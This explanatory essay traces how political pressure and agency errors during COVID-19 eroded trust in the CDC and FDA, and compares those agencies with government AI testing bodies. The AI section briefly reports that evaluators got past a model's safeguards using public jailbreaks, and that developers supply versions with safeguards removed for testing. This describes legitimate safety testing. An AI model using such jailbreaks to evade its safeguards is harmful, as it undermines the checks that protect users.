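# How COVID-19 Politicized Public Health Agencies, and What It Means for AI Safety Bodies

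## What the health agencies and the AI testing bodies are, and what politicization means

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did more than any other federal agencies to shape the US response to COVID-19. In early 2020, large majorities of both parties viewed the CDC favorably. By late 2021, Republicans and Democrats held nearly opposite opinions of it, and courts and state legislatures had begun to cut back emergency health powers. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Their staff, like those of the health agencies, report technical findings to politicians and companies that may not welcome them, so the pandemic is a natural precedent to examine. How far it applies depends a good deal on what each body does and what the law lets it do.

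### Who did what in US public health before 2020

American states and cities set up boards of health in the nineteenth century, often with broad powers, and 40 of the 45 states had a health department by the end of the century, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, a report to Congress on the agency's history and possible reform (Sekar, 2024). State and local officials still held most of the coercive powers in 2020. Governors, mayors and health officers could close schools and businesses, isolate the sick and require masks. No federal agency had a general power to do these things.

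The CDC worked mostly through money, data and advice. It began in 1946 as a small centre for fighting malaria and became the lead federal agency for disease prevention, within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Congressional Research Service, in *The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (2025), counts more than 100 CDC surveillance systems, which track diseases over time. State and local health departments supply much of the data, usually under voluntary agreements. The agency also develops laboratory test kits, publishes guidance for doctors and the public, and funds a large part of the states' public health work. In the 2023 financial year it awarded over $12.6 billion in grants, 70% of it to government bodies. The service describes the CDC as "not primarily a regulatory agency". The main exception relevant here is a set of quarantine rules on the spread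 of disease from abroad and between states. The agency's attempts to use its quarantine powers more widely during the pandemic led to court cases.

A CDC recommendation on masks or distancing bound almost nobody until a state, school district or employer adopted it. The difference between federal advice and a local order was hard for parents to see when a school closed, and people angry about the order could easily blame the CDC, whose advice local officials had cited.

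The FDA, by contrast, is a full regulator. A company ordinarily cannot sell a new drug or vaccine in the United States until the agency approves it. *Title 21* of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to review research "promptly and efficiently" and to ensure that drugs are safe and effective. These duties conflict when patients are dying and the evidence is thin. For such emergencies, Congress has allowed the agency to issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which requires less evidence than full approval. The FDA must find that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency has to judge how much evidence is enough, and pressure can influence that judgement.

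The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts whom the health secretary appoints. Once the FDA had licensed a vaccine, ACIP voted on who should receive it and when, and the CDC director decided whether to adopt the recommendation. The votes were advisory, but they determined which vaccines most private insurers had to cover without charge and which ones the federal Vaccines for Children programme bought. Roughly half of US children qualify for that programme.

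### Who appoints the heads, and who can dismiss them

The president appoints the heads of both agencies. Since November 1988, presidents have needed the Senate's consent to appoint an FDA commissioner. They typically appointed the CDC director without it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and did not need it during the pandemic. Congress added the requirement for the CDC director in December 2022, but under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code it took effect only on 20 January 2025.

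The statutes that create these two posts contain no removal protection, a rule that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct. The president can therefore dismiss either head over a policy disagreement. Senate confirmation does mean that only the president personally can fire a director, according to CIDRAP's *CDC director fired after she 'refused to rubber-stamp' Kennedy's vaccine directives*. When the White House dismissed the CDC director Susan Monarez in August 2025, her lawyers rejected the notice as legally deficient because it came from White House personnel staff, but she still lost the post. A year later the Senate confirmed a successor, Erica Schwartz, by 51 votes to 44, according to the American Hospital Association's *Erica Schwartz confirmed by Senate as new CDC director*.

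Both statutes give the main legal powers to the health secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, who acts "through" the director or the commissioner. The secretary can therefore overrule an agency head without removing them. The CDC's legal basis is also weaker than its age suggests. Sekar points out that no single statute defines its mission, structure and programmes, and that successive reorganizations by the department have shaped it. Codification means writing a body's existence, duties and funding into a statute so that the executive alone cannot abolish or remake it. Congress has codified the director's post and some CDC programmes, but not the agency as a whole.

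### How people regarded the agencies at the start of 2020

In September 2019, 80% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the CDC, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported by Courthouse News. *Public Expresses Favorable Views of a Number of Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2019) found that wide majorities of both parties shared that opinion. Pew's next survey, described in *Public Holds Broadly Favorable Views of Many Federal Agencies* (Pew Research Center, 2020), took place in the last week of March 2020, when much of the country was already under stay-at-home orders. It found that 79% of Americans viewed the CDC favourably, including 84% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The gap between the parties was 49 points for Immigration and Customs Enforcement but only seven for the CDC, which is not much more than chance could produce in a survey of about a thousand people.

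Gallup got lower numbers when it asked whether an agency was doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. In April 2019, 64% rated the CDC excellent or good and 44% the FDA, according to Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021). The FDA therefore entered the pandemic with much lower approval than the CDC. The CDC's own rating had dropped to 50% during the 2014 Ebola outbreak but had since recovered.

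Party already mildly affected how Americans saw federal agencies, and the president's party tended to view them more favourably. With Donald Trump in office, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to eight of the ten agencies in Pew's March 2020 survey. The CDC was one of the agencies where party made little difference. Neither pollster asked whether people believed the CDC's findings or would follow its advice in an emergency, which is closer to what "trust" means in most of the later argument.

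### Three meanings of politicization

People who say that the pandemic "politicized" the health agencies may mean any of these:

- Politicians control what an agency finds or says. The O'Neill Institute (2020), a health-law centre at Georgetown University, used the word this way in November 2020, in a summary that accused the Trump administration of having "politicized and undermined" the work of the CDC and the FDA.
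- Trust in the agency splits by party. In September 2021, 72% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job.
- The agency presents value judgements as if science settled them. Suppose a health official announces that the science requires schools to stay closed. Research can estimate how much closing them slows an epidemic and how much children fall behind. It cannot settle how many lost weeks of teaching are worth one avoided death.

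Each of these can happen without the others. A White House can have a paragraph cut from a report without the public hearing of it, which leaves trust unchanged. Trust can split by party without any interference, because a new president takes office and each party's supporters change their minds about the government. And an agency free of outside pressure can still mix its own values into its advice, perhaps more easily because nobody is there to object.

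The remedies also differ, and sometimes conflict. Protecting officials from removal makes it harder for a president to punish an unwelcome finding, but it also makes those officials less answerable to voters. That makes the problem worse if the complaint is that unelected experts were deciding questions of value. Someone who wants to shield the agencies from politicians and someone who wants them under firmer democratic control can both sincerely oppose politicization.

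Using one word for both the interference and the loss of trust also obscures the question of what caused the loss, which has to be settled by evidence. The O'Neill Institute's summary attributes the loss to the administration's conduct, while critics of the CDC, as Sekar records, attribute it to guidance that was confusing or favoured certain interest groups.

Some political direction of an agency is proper. Elected officials are entitled to decide whether schools close, for example. Political control becomes objectionable when officials decide what the agency reports about the likely effects of closures.

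### The AI testing bodies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and until recently governments had few staff able to find out what the models could do.

On 1 November 2023, the Commerce Department under President Biden announced the US body, an AI Safety Institute that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead. NIST is a measurement laboratory inside the department that has long tested technology companies submit voluntarily, such as facial recognition software. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

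It has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer face such limits. Early in 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who supported keeping the institute, had already written in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that many people in Washington thought it worked to make AI "woke" or to censor it. Ball knew of no document from the institute that fitted the charge, and blamed the Biden administration for stretching "AI safety" to cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The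 Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page describes the change as recognition of an advancing frontier. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's pages use both abbreviations, but CAISI is more familiar.

CAISI has no regulatory powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps to write voluntary standards. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"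 by foreign governments. The same office therefore measures a product's risks and advocates for its makers. The FDA also has two duties, but both concern public health.

In March 2025, Brookings described the institute as temporary and urged Congress to authorize it permanently. Three months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reorganized it without needing a vote in Congress.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the closest counterpart. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. It too has no regulatory powers, and it tests models with the companies' consent.

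The European Union's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024 and can compel them to comply. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the Office, the Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

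### What a model evaluation produces, and who uses it

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Some evaluations consist of questions with known answers. Others test whether the model can complete a task, such as repairing software. Testers may also attack the safeguards with prompts designed to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse ("jailbreaks").

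The US institute's first published evaluation, from November 2024, is typical of its work. According to Brookings, the testers examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber skills and software development, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They found it more capable than its predecessor, and got past its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. The second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, found it stronger than the comparison models in some areas and weaker in others. Although this testing was "pre-deployment", the report came out on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the model's public release.

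The tests produce a set of scores relative to other models and a list of weaknesses, with no pass mark. CAISI's review of a model ends in a report, and the company decides whether to release the model, whereas the FDA's decision on a vaccine binds the manufacturer. How much danger is too much is a value judgement that the scores can't settle, and a testing body would be making that judgement if it declared a model "safe".

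Developers use the test results first, to repair what the testers find. They often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. National security officials from other departments also use the results and may take part in the tests. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, and it publishes assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional suggests a wider audience, such as a hospital that wants to know whether it can rely on a system to update patients' records. For now, most people never read an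 evaluation, whereas in 2020 nearly everyone had a view on the CDC's advice about masks.

### From crisis to legal limits

The health agencies became partisan objects in stages. First, a crisis meant that their findings suddenly did serious damage to some people's interests. Elected officials pressured the agencies over their findings and approvals, while the agencies, working fast on poor evidence, made serious errors of their own. Trust then split by party, partly because of partisan cues, which are signals from trusted politicians and commentators about what supporters should think of an agency or its advice. The agencies lost staff and leaders, and courts and legislatures narrowed health officials' powers.

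The links did not always come in that order. Some states cut their health officers' powers within a year of the first lockdowns, well before the worst losses of federal staff, and dismissing a director can cause a loss of trust as well as result from one. People also disagree about how to describe the last link, the new limits on the agencies. Many public health officials saw the limits as damage, while many of the legislators who voted for them saw a democratic correction of agencies that had overreached.

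## How elected officials pressed the agencies over findings and approvals

Much of the evidence about political pressure in 2020 comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which Democrats controlled and James Clyburn of South Carolina chaired. Its reports are accusatory, and its majority had an obvious interest in making a Republican president look bad. But its main witnesses were Trump appointees, including CDC director Robert Redfield and FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn, and it published many of the emails it relied on. The testimony and emails deserve more weight than the subcommittee's descriptions of them.

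### Briefings, weekly reports and testing advice at the CDC

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that disruption to daily life might be severe. Stock prices fell sharply and the president was angry. That afternoon the health secretary, Alex Azar, said at a second briefing that the disease was contained. The next day Vice President Mike Pence took over the White House task force, and his office began clearing all major media requests about the virus.

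The CDC held 17 telephone briefings in January and February, but they soon stopped and did not resume until 12 June. Nobody formally banned them. Redfield recalled that "for a while, none of our briefings were approved", and his deputy, Anne Schuchat, said that staff eventually stopped asking. In early April a Pence aide refused outright a briefing on deaths among children and the new advice to wear cloth masks, because the aide thought it duplicated the White House's own briefings. Governments often want a single voice in an emergency, but the CDC official who had requested the briefing could not remember the White House covering the same subjects in the same depth.

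Political appointees also pressed the CDC over the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the journal in which it publishes its findings on outbreaks. Before the pandemic, they did not see drafts. In May 2020 Schuchat published an article there on the government's early response, and officials were reportedly upset that it did not conclude the government had done everything possible. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, called her about it, which no chief of staff had done in her 33 years at the agency. According to two of Redfield's aides, Azar threatened to take over approval of the reports if the CDC did not "get in line". The CDC gave way and added political appointees to the list of people who received summaries of forthcoming articles.

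Michael Caputo, a Trump ally, ran public affairs at HHS, and Paul Alexander was his adviser. After Alexander complained about an article on how the virus had arrived from Europe, the CDC changed its title to refer to "limited" early spread. The CDC also cut a mention of schools from an article about an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia. That article came out two days late, about fifteen minutes after Redfield finished testifying to Congress. An article on soaring prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, due on 30 June, did not appear until 4 September.

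On 8 August Alexander demanded by email that the CDC stop publishing until he had read and adjusted what it planned to release, but the CDC did not comply. One editor testified that her superior had told her to delete the email and that she understood the instruction to come from Redfield, who denied giving it. Alexander left in September, after *Politico* asked about his messages.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that appointees tried to alter, delay or rebut at least 19 scientific reports and succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. CDC officials maintained that the science remained intact, and the known changes mostly concern titles, framing and timing. But a warning about a surge in prescriptions for an unproven drug loses much of its value when it comes out nine weeks late.

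Guidance was easier to change because the White House already had to clear it. On 24 August 2020, the CDC stopped recommending testing for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. Several officials said the change came from Scott Atlas, who had joined the White House weeks earlier as a presidential adviser. Deborah Birx, the White House response coordinator, wrote in an email that Atlas thought only sick people should be tested and that finding cases was bad for the president's re-election chances. She opposed him, so her email is weaker evidence of his motives than of the pressure, which Redfield confirmed separately.

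The task force had approved a draft that told contacts to isolate for 14 days, but the published version left out even that instruction. Birx saw testing fall steeply over the next three weeks. On 18 September, after an outcry from public health experts, the CDC again advised contacts to get tested. Redfield said Atlas then berated him for acting without the task force's approval.

### Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

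The FDA's approvals were harder to influence by editing documents. An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires an application, data and a legal finding, so officials pressed the FDA on how much evidence was enough and how soon it had to decide.

On 19 March 2020 Trump, with FDA commissioner Hahn beside him, said that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients. Health secretary Azar told Hahn to look into hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine after a Fox News host had discussed them. Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, forwarded Hahn emails from another television presenter. On 28 March the FDA authorized emergency use of the drugs for certain hospital patients.

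The August 2022 report of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis documents a great deal of high-level interest in the drug but no order to authorize it. The bar for an EUA is low, and a regulator could have thought in good faith in March 2020 that the drug met it. But Rick Bright, a senior HHS official, alleged in a complaint that the department had retaliated against him for objecting to political interference over the drug.

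The FDA revoked its emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine on 15 June, after a trial had shown no benefit and doctors had reported dangerous heart rhythms. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, who had no medical training, did not accept the decision. He worked with Steven Hatfill, a virologist and unpaid White House adviser, to win a new authorization that would also cover patients outside hospital. Hatfill drafted the application and picked Henry Ford Health System, in Detroit, to submit it. He told his contact there never to mention the White House together with his name, so the FDA received what looked like an independent request from a hospital.

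The FDA refused the request around 10 August. Hatfill persisted. He offered researchers millions of dollars in federal money for a new trial, which apparently never materialized, and urged Meadows to dismiss Hahn and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist. When asked whether any pressure on him had been inappropriate, Hahn cited pressure from Navarro.

Convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who have recovered, was harder to judge. The FDA was ready to authorize it in mid-August 2020 when Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials objected that the evidence was thin. The FDA then sought more data. Trump reportedly wanted the decision by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened on Monday. On Saturday he accused the "deep state" at the FDA of stalling, and on Sunday the FDA issued the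 emergency use authorization (EUA). The FDA's biologics chief, Peter Marks, had already told Hahn to expect the last analysis that Sunday, so Trump's accusation may have affected the date less than it seems.

Hahn did more damage at the press conference, when he said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 patients with COVID-19. The 35% came from comparing patients who received plasma rich in antibodies with patients who received plasma containing fewer, so it could not show that plasma was better than no plasma. The 35% was also a relative reduction in deaths. If ten in every hundred patients die, a 35% reduction saves three or four of them.

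Hahn apologized publicly the next day without clearing it with the administration. HHS soon had the FDA cancel the contract of the consultant who had advised him to apologize. Trump and Azar had made similar claims and did not correct them.

### Why the FDA held out over vaccine follow-up

During the summer of 2020 the FDA told vaccine manufacturers that an EUA application should include data from phase three, the final large trials, with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. This meant at least half of the volunteers had to be followed for two months or more. Hahn said the agency chose this period based on the scientific literature and its own experience of when harmful effects appear. The leading vaccines needed two doses several weeks apart, so it became clear that no company could qualify before the presidential election on 3 November.

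The FDA sent the formal guidance to HHS and the White House in September. Azar's aides questioned whether so much follow-up was appropriate, and Meadows objected to the 60-day follow-up period. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. The White House neither approved nor rejected the document for nearly two weeks.

On 6 October the FDA published the briefing papers for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. An appendix set out the advice it had given to manufacturers, including the two months of follow-up. Hahn had warned the White House that the papers were coming but had not asked permission. Meadows called later that day to say that the formal guidance now had approval.

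The FDA was in a much stronger position on vaccines than it had been on plasma. Manufacturers had learned the standard in the summer, while they were still designing their trials. In September nine of them publicly promised to apply only after a phase three trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective, so a weaker rule might not have produced an earlier application. The World Health Organization, in its draft criteria, asked for more safety data than the FDA did. The advisers' meeting gave the agency a way to publish the standard without White House approval.

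Hahn also argued that any change to the guidance would reach the press and make people less willing to take the vaccine, which should have persuaded a president who badly wanted one. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that he told the panel he "totally supported the science and the clinical data" behind the guidance.

None of this provided legal protection, since Azar could still have overruled the commissioner. Hahn later told the subcommittee that Congress should consider making the FDA independent of HHS.

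Pfizer applied for emergency use authorization on 20 November. The FDA's advisers met on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency would authorize the vaccine. The next day Trump publicly demanded its release, and Meadows made an unfinished remark by phone that Hahn took as a possible threat to his job. The FDA issued the authorization that day. Since the agency had already decided, the remark is very unlikely to have changed the outcome, but it gave people who distrusted the vaccine a reason to think it had.

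### Boosters and school guidance under Biden

On 18 August 2021 the Biden administration announced that adults could get booster doses from the week of 20 September. The plan depended on an FDA evaluation and a recommendation from the CDC's vaccine advisers, ACIP, neither of which had happened yet. The heads of the CDC and the FDA had signed the announcement, so politicians were not overruling them. But the agencies' reviewers now faced a public deadline and a publicly announced expected outcome before they had finished examining the data.

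Two weeks later the FDA disclosed that Marion Gruber, the director of its vaccines office, and her deputy, Philip Krause, were leaving. Thomas Massie, the Republican chairman of a House Judiciary subcommittee, later cited the departures in a statement that "politics overruled science", according to Heartland Daily News (2024). In mid-September both officials signed an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the general population did not yet need boosters. The article is better evidence for Massie's claim than the timing of the departures, which does not prove it alone. It shows that the two officials disagreed with the plan, but not that they left because of it.

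The White House announcement turned a scientific review into a public test of whether the agencies would back the president, but it did not determine their first decision. On 17 September the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, and supported them for older and high-risk people. The FDA authorized a narrower programme than the White House had announced. It included people whose jobs exposed them to the virus, a group that ACIP voted to leave out and that the CDC director, Rochelle Walensky, put back in. Both agencies opened boosters to all adults in November.

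The American Federation of Teachers, an outside ally of the administration, saw the CDC's plans for the February 2021 school guidance and proposed wording. Emails made public that May showed that the CDC had adopted at least two of the union's suggestions almost word for word. One concerned remote work for teachers at high medical risk, and the other noted that the guidance might need updating if a new variant spread. Reason's *COVID-19 Exposed the Truth About the CDC*, an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine that strongly criticizes both administrations, claims that union leaders "surreptitiously" wrote the guidance, but supplying two passages is well short of that. The Post Millennial, a conservative site, reports that the larger National Education Association influenced the CDC's advice on masks in schools.

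Consulting a union can be proper, since teachers know how schools work, but readers took the document as the CDC's view of the evidence and could not tell which sentences came from an organization with a stake in the answer. The same objection applies to an April 2020 CDC memorandum on an outbreak at a Smithfield pork plant in South Dakota. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Trump officials had worked with Smithfield executives to weaken the memorandum's recommendations.

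Critics also suspected that politics influenced the CDC's changing advice on masks. Reason points out that the agency dropped its indoor mask recommendation for most Americans on the Friday before Biden's 2022 State of the Union address, although the supporting data were months old. The timing is suggestive, but no document comparable to the 2020 emails supports the suspicion.

### What the investigators found

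The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a nonpartisan agency that audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined the CDC, the FDA, the NIH and the HHS office for emergency preparedness. None had a procedure that defined political interference or set out how staff should report it. FDA officials said they would send a complaint through a process meant for scientific disagreements. At the CDC, complaints would have gone to senior leaders case by case.

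The four agencies could not identify any formal internal complaints of political interference from 2010 to 2021, a period spanning three presidencies. Yet employees at the CDC, the FDA and the NIH told GAO that they had seen what they took to be interference. They had not reported it because they feared retaliation, did not know how to, or assumed that their leaders already knew. GAO interviewed only 16 employees, ran a confidential hotline, and did not verify employees' accounts, so its findings cannot establish how common interference was. They do show that the lack of formal complaints was very weak evidence that no interference had occurred.

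All the agencies accepted GAO's recommendations. GAO records that the FDA adopted a definition of political interference and a procedure for reporting it in December 2023, and the CDC did so in October 2024. The CDC's definition covers "inappropriately shaping or interfering in" science for political advantage but doesn't specify what is inappropriate. Training was optional, and by March 2025 only 131 of the CDC's more than ten thousand employees had taken it.

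The House reached two sets of conclusions. When the Democratic majority issued its final report in December 2022, Clyburn described an "unprecedented campaign to undermine" the health agencies, according to Common Dreams (2022). Steve Scalise, the panel's senior Republican, had already dismissed its August report as the work of a "sham panel" pursuing a vendetta against Trump, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

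Republicans took control of the House and its pandemic subcommittee in January 2023. Their final report, which the House Oversight Committee published on 2 December 2024 as an "after action review", criticized the CDC for giving the teachers' union access to its school guidance. It also accused the FDA of rushing full approval of the Pfizer vaccine to suit Biden's vaccine mandates.

Each majority concentrated on the other party's president, but the evidence is stronger for 2020 than for 2021. The evidence that appointees changed scientific publications in 2020 includes drafts, emails, and sworn or transcribed accounts, and officials of the same administration confirm much of it. For 2021, there is good evidence of premature announcements and privileged access, but less evidence that anyone altered a finding.

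### Where direction becomes interference

Defenders of political control answer the charge of interference by pointing out that voters choose the president and can remove him, whereas nobody elects the head of a CDC division. Reason quotes James Mason, who ran the CDC in the 1980s, calling political oversight of the agency "inherent and necessary", though he also thought its leaders had to stand up to politicians when needed. Britain built the same principle into its scientific advisory group for emergencies. *The War Over Science* (Long, 2021) quotes the group's rule that the government is "not beholden" to its advice, which is one of several things ministers consider.

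On that view, some of what the Democratic report calls interference was ordinary government. In the summer of 2020 CDC staff wanted to require masks on public transport, and officials outside HHS refused. Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's quarantine division, believed the order would have saved lives, and he may well have been right. But elected officials are entitled to decide whether to impose a legal duty on millions of travellers, and nobody asked Cetron to change his evidence. The same goes for Pence's decision that autumn not to extend the ban on cruise ships. Redfield issued a conditional order instead, and was prepared to lose his job over it.

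The order of 20 March 2020 that expelled migrants at the land borders is harder to defend. Controlling immigration is a legitimate political aim, but the law allowed such an order only if there was a danger to public health. Cetron said that the order was "handed to us" from outside the CDC, and that his team examined the data and could not substantiate the case for it. He withdrew from the work, and Redfield signed the order. The decision came first, and the scientific grounds were supplied afterwards to fit it. The Biden administration kept using the order for more than a year before trying to end it, so the objection applies to both administrations.

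Much depends on whose name guidance is published under. In May 2020 the White House had the CDC take down its advice to churches and post a version without the references to face coverings and the suggestions for online services. A government may give worship more latitude than experts would, and the White House could have announced and defended that as its own decision. Instead, the CDC's website presented the revised version as the agency's health advice, while Jay Butler, the CDC official in charge, was writing to colleagues that it was "not good public health".

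The two-month standard for vaccines is the most difficult case, because it rested partly on a value judgement about how many deaths from delay to accept for a lower risk of missing a rare harm. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States did. Trump told Hahn he wanted speed to save lives, and an elected government could have argued for a shorter period on that ground. Azar could have ordered one, published his reasons and taken responsibility for the result. Instead, the White House held back the guidance without making a decision, while Trump publicly linked it to election day. Marks complained to Hahn that the ambiguity was "creating more problems than a decision one way or the other".

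## How the agencies' own errors and reversals fed the conflict

The health agencies made some of their most damaging mistakes without any pressure from politicians. The CDC sent out a coronavirus test that did not work properly. Officials gave advice on masks, distancing and vaccines with more confidence than the evidence supported, then had to change it publicly. They often presented decisions about schools, which required choosing between competing harms, as research findings. Better laboratory management would have prevented the faulty test but not the other mistakes.

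### The faulty test kits

China published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and within four weeks the CDC had sent test kits to 110 public health laboratories. The test copied specific stretches of the virus's genetic material until there was enough to produce a fluorescent signal. Within days, some laboratories reported a signal from samples that contained no virus.

CDC scientists eventually found two faults, which they described in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel* (2021). Synthetic viral material had contaminated one component while the manufactured batch was in a research laboratory for quality checks. A design flaw in another component let two of its short DNA strands stick to each other, which set off the copying reaction with no virus present.

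The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) explains how such faults got through. The laboratory in charge had two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for making test kits, because its work was research. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. For lack of space, a second CDC laboratory made synthetic virus and test ingredients at the same time, which it normally avoided because of the contamination risk. Staff used roughly four versions of the quality control procedures and could not tell which was current. Managers kept asking when the test would be ready, but none supervised the science.

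Accounts differ on what laboratory officials knew before the kits shipped. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, which carries NPR's reporting on an unreleased internal review, they knew that the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. The inspector general, citing the CDC's own analysis, reports that staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. The inspector general is clear, however, that the kits left before quality control was complete. BuzzFeed News questioned whether the small laboratory deserved the blame it received, given decades of neglect by Congress and successive administrations.

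The CDC distributed a working kit by 28 February, about three weeks after the faulty one. The delay mattered more because other laboratories could not fill the gap. Once the health secretary had declared an emergency in early February, a laboratory needed an EUA from the FDA to use its own test on patients. Reason claims that the CDC "banned" other laboratories from developing tests, but the CDC had no power to do so. The FDA did not relax its rule until 29 February. By then the virus was spreading undetected in Washington State, and officials across the country were about to decide on closures with little idea of how many people had it.

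### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not effectively protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Fauci gave similar advice on television in March. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep apart.

Officials had some grounds both for advising against masks in February and for recommending them in April. Earlier trials of masks against influenza had shown little clear benefit outside hospitals, and hospitals were running short of masks. Doctors had reported since January that people could infect others before they felt ill, but nobody knew how often. By April there was much more evidence of such spread, which was a good reason to change the advice. In February, though, officials could have said that the evidence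 was weak and that hospitals needed the masks more, instead of claiming that masks were "not effective", which nobody had shown.

Political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee wrote *In Covid's Wake* (2025), a prominent critique of the experts. In Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19*, they write that officials played down masks when health workers needed them, then exaggerated the evidence for masks when they wanted the public to wear them. For example, Redfield told senators in September 2020 that a mask was more guaranteed to protect him than a vaccine, and Reason notes that the CDC later publicized figures on cloth masks that were not statistically significant. Parmet (2026), a public health law scholar who defends much of the pandemic response, reviews the book in *Reflections and Revisionism* and also counts the early statements against masks as clear errors.

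Much of the later quarrel confused whether masks work with whether mask policies work. Joshua Weitz, a biologist who models epidemics, points out in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid* (2025) that masks can be effective even when mask policies are not. A good mask filters out most of the virus, but a mandate may still achieve little if people wear poor masks, or wear masks outdoors and take them off in a crowded room.

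### Six feet, and the air

The advice to stay six feet apart was based on older research into the droplets that people cough out, most of which fall within a metre or two. It was reasonable to tell people to keep some distance, but no study had identified six feet as the safe distance. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended one metre. Fauci later told House investigators that the six-foot rule "sort of just appeared". The rule was a burden on schools, since a classroom with desks six feet apart holds far fewer children. In March 2021 the CDC reduced the distance to three feet for most pupils.

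The rule also assumed that the virus travelled mainly in large droplets, but people could catch it from air that others had breathed out some time before. In March 2020 the WHO announced that the virus was not airborne, and Parmet notes that it took two years to say that it was. The CDC moved faster, but awkwardly. In September 2020 it posted a statement that the virus spread through the air, then withdrew it three days later, saying it had posted a draft by mistake. In October it acknowledged that airborne spread sometimes happened. It did not list inhalation first among the ways the virus spread until May 2021.

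Weitz calls this error avoidable, because evidence of long-distance transmission was public in early 2020. He thinks the authorities were wrong to demand incontrovertible evidence before giving up flawed assumptions. As a result, people who believed the virus spread through droplets wiped down their shopping and paid too little attention to ventilation. In a reply to Macedo and Lee, the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall recall that several states also advised that going to work or church was safer than going to a beach or playground, although transmission was far lower outdoors.

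### Whether vaccinated people could spread the virus

The large vaccine trials of 2020 measured whether people fell ill. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases, but its trial was not designed to show whether vaccinated people could still catch the virus without symptoms and pass it on. In late March 2021 the CDC published a study of about 4,000 health workers and other frontline staff, in which full vaccination cut infections by 90%. Walensky, who had replaced Redfield in January, went beyond this finding and said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The agency qualified her remark within days.

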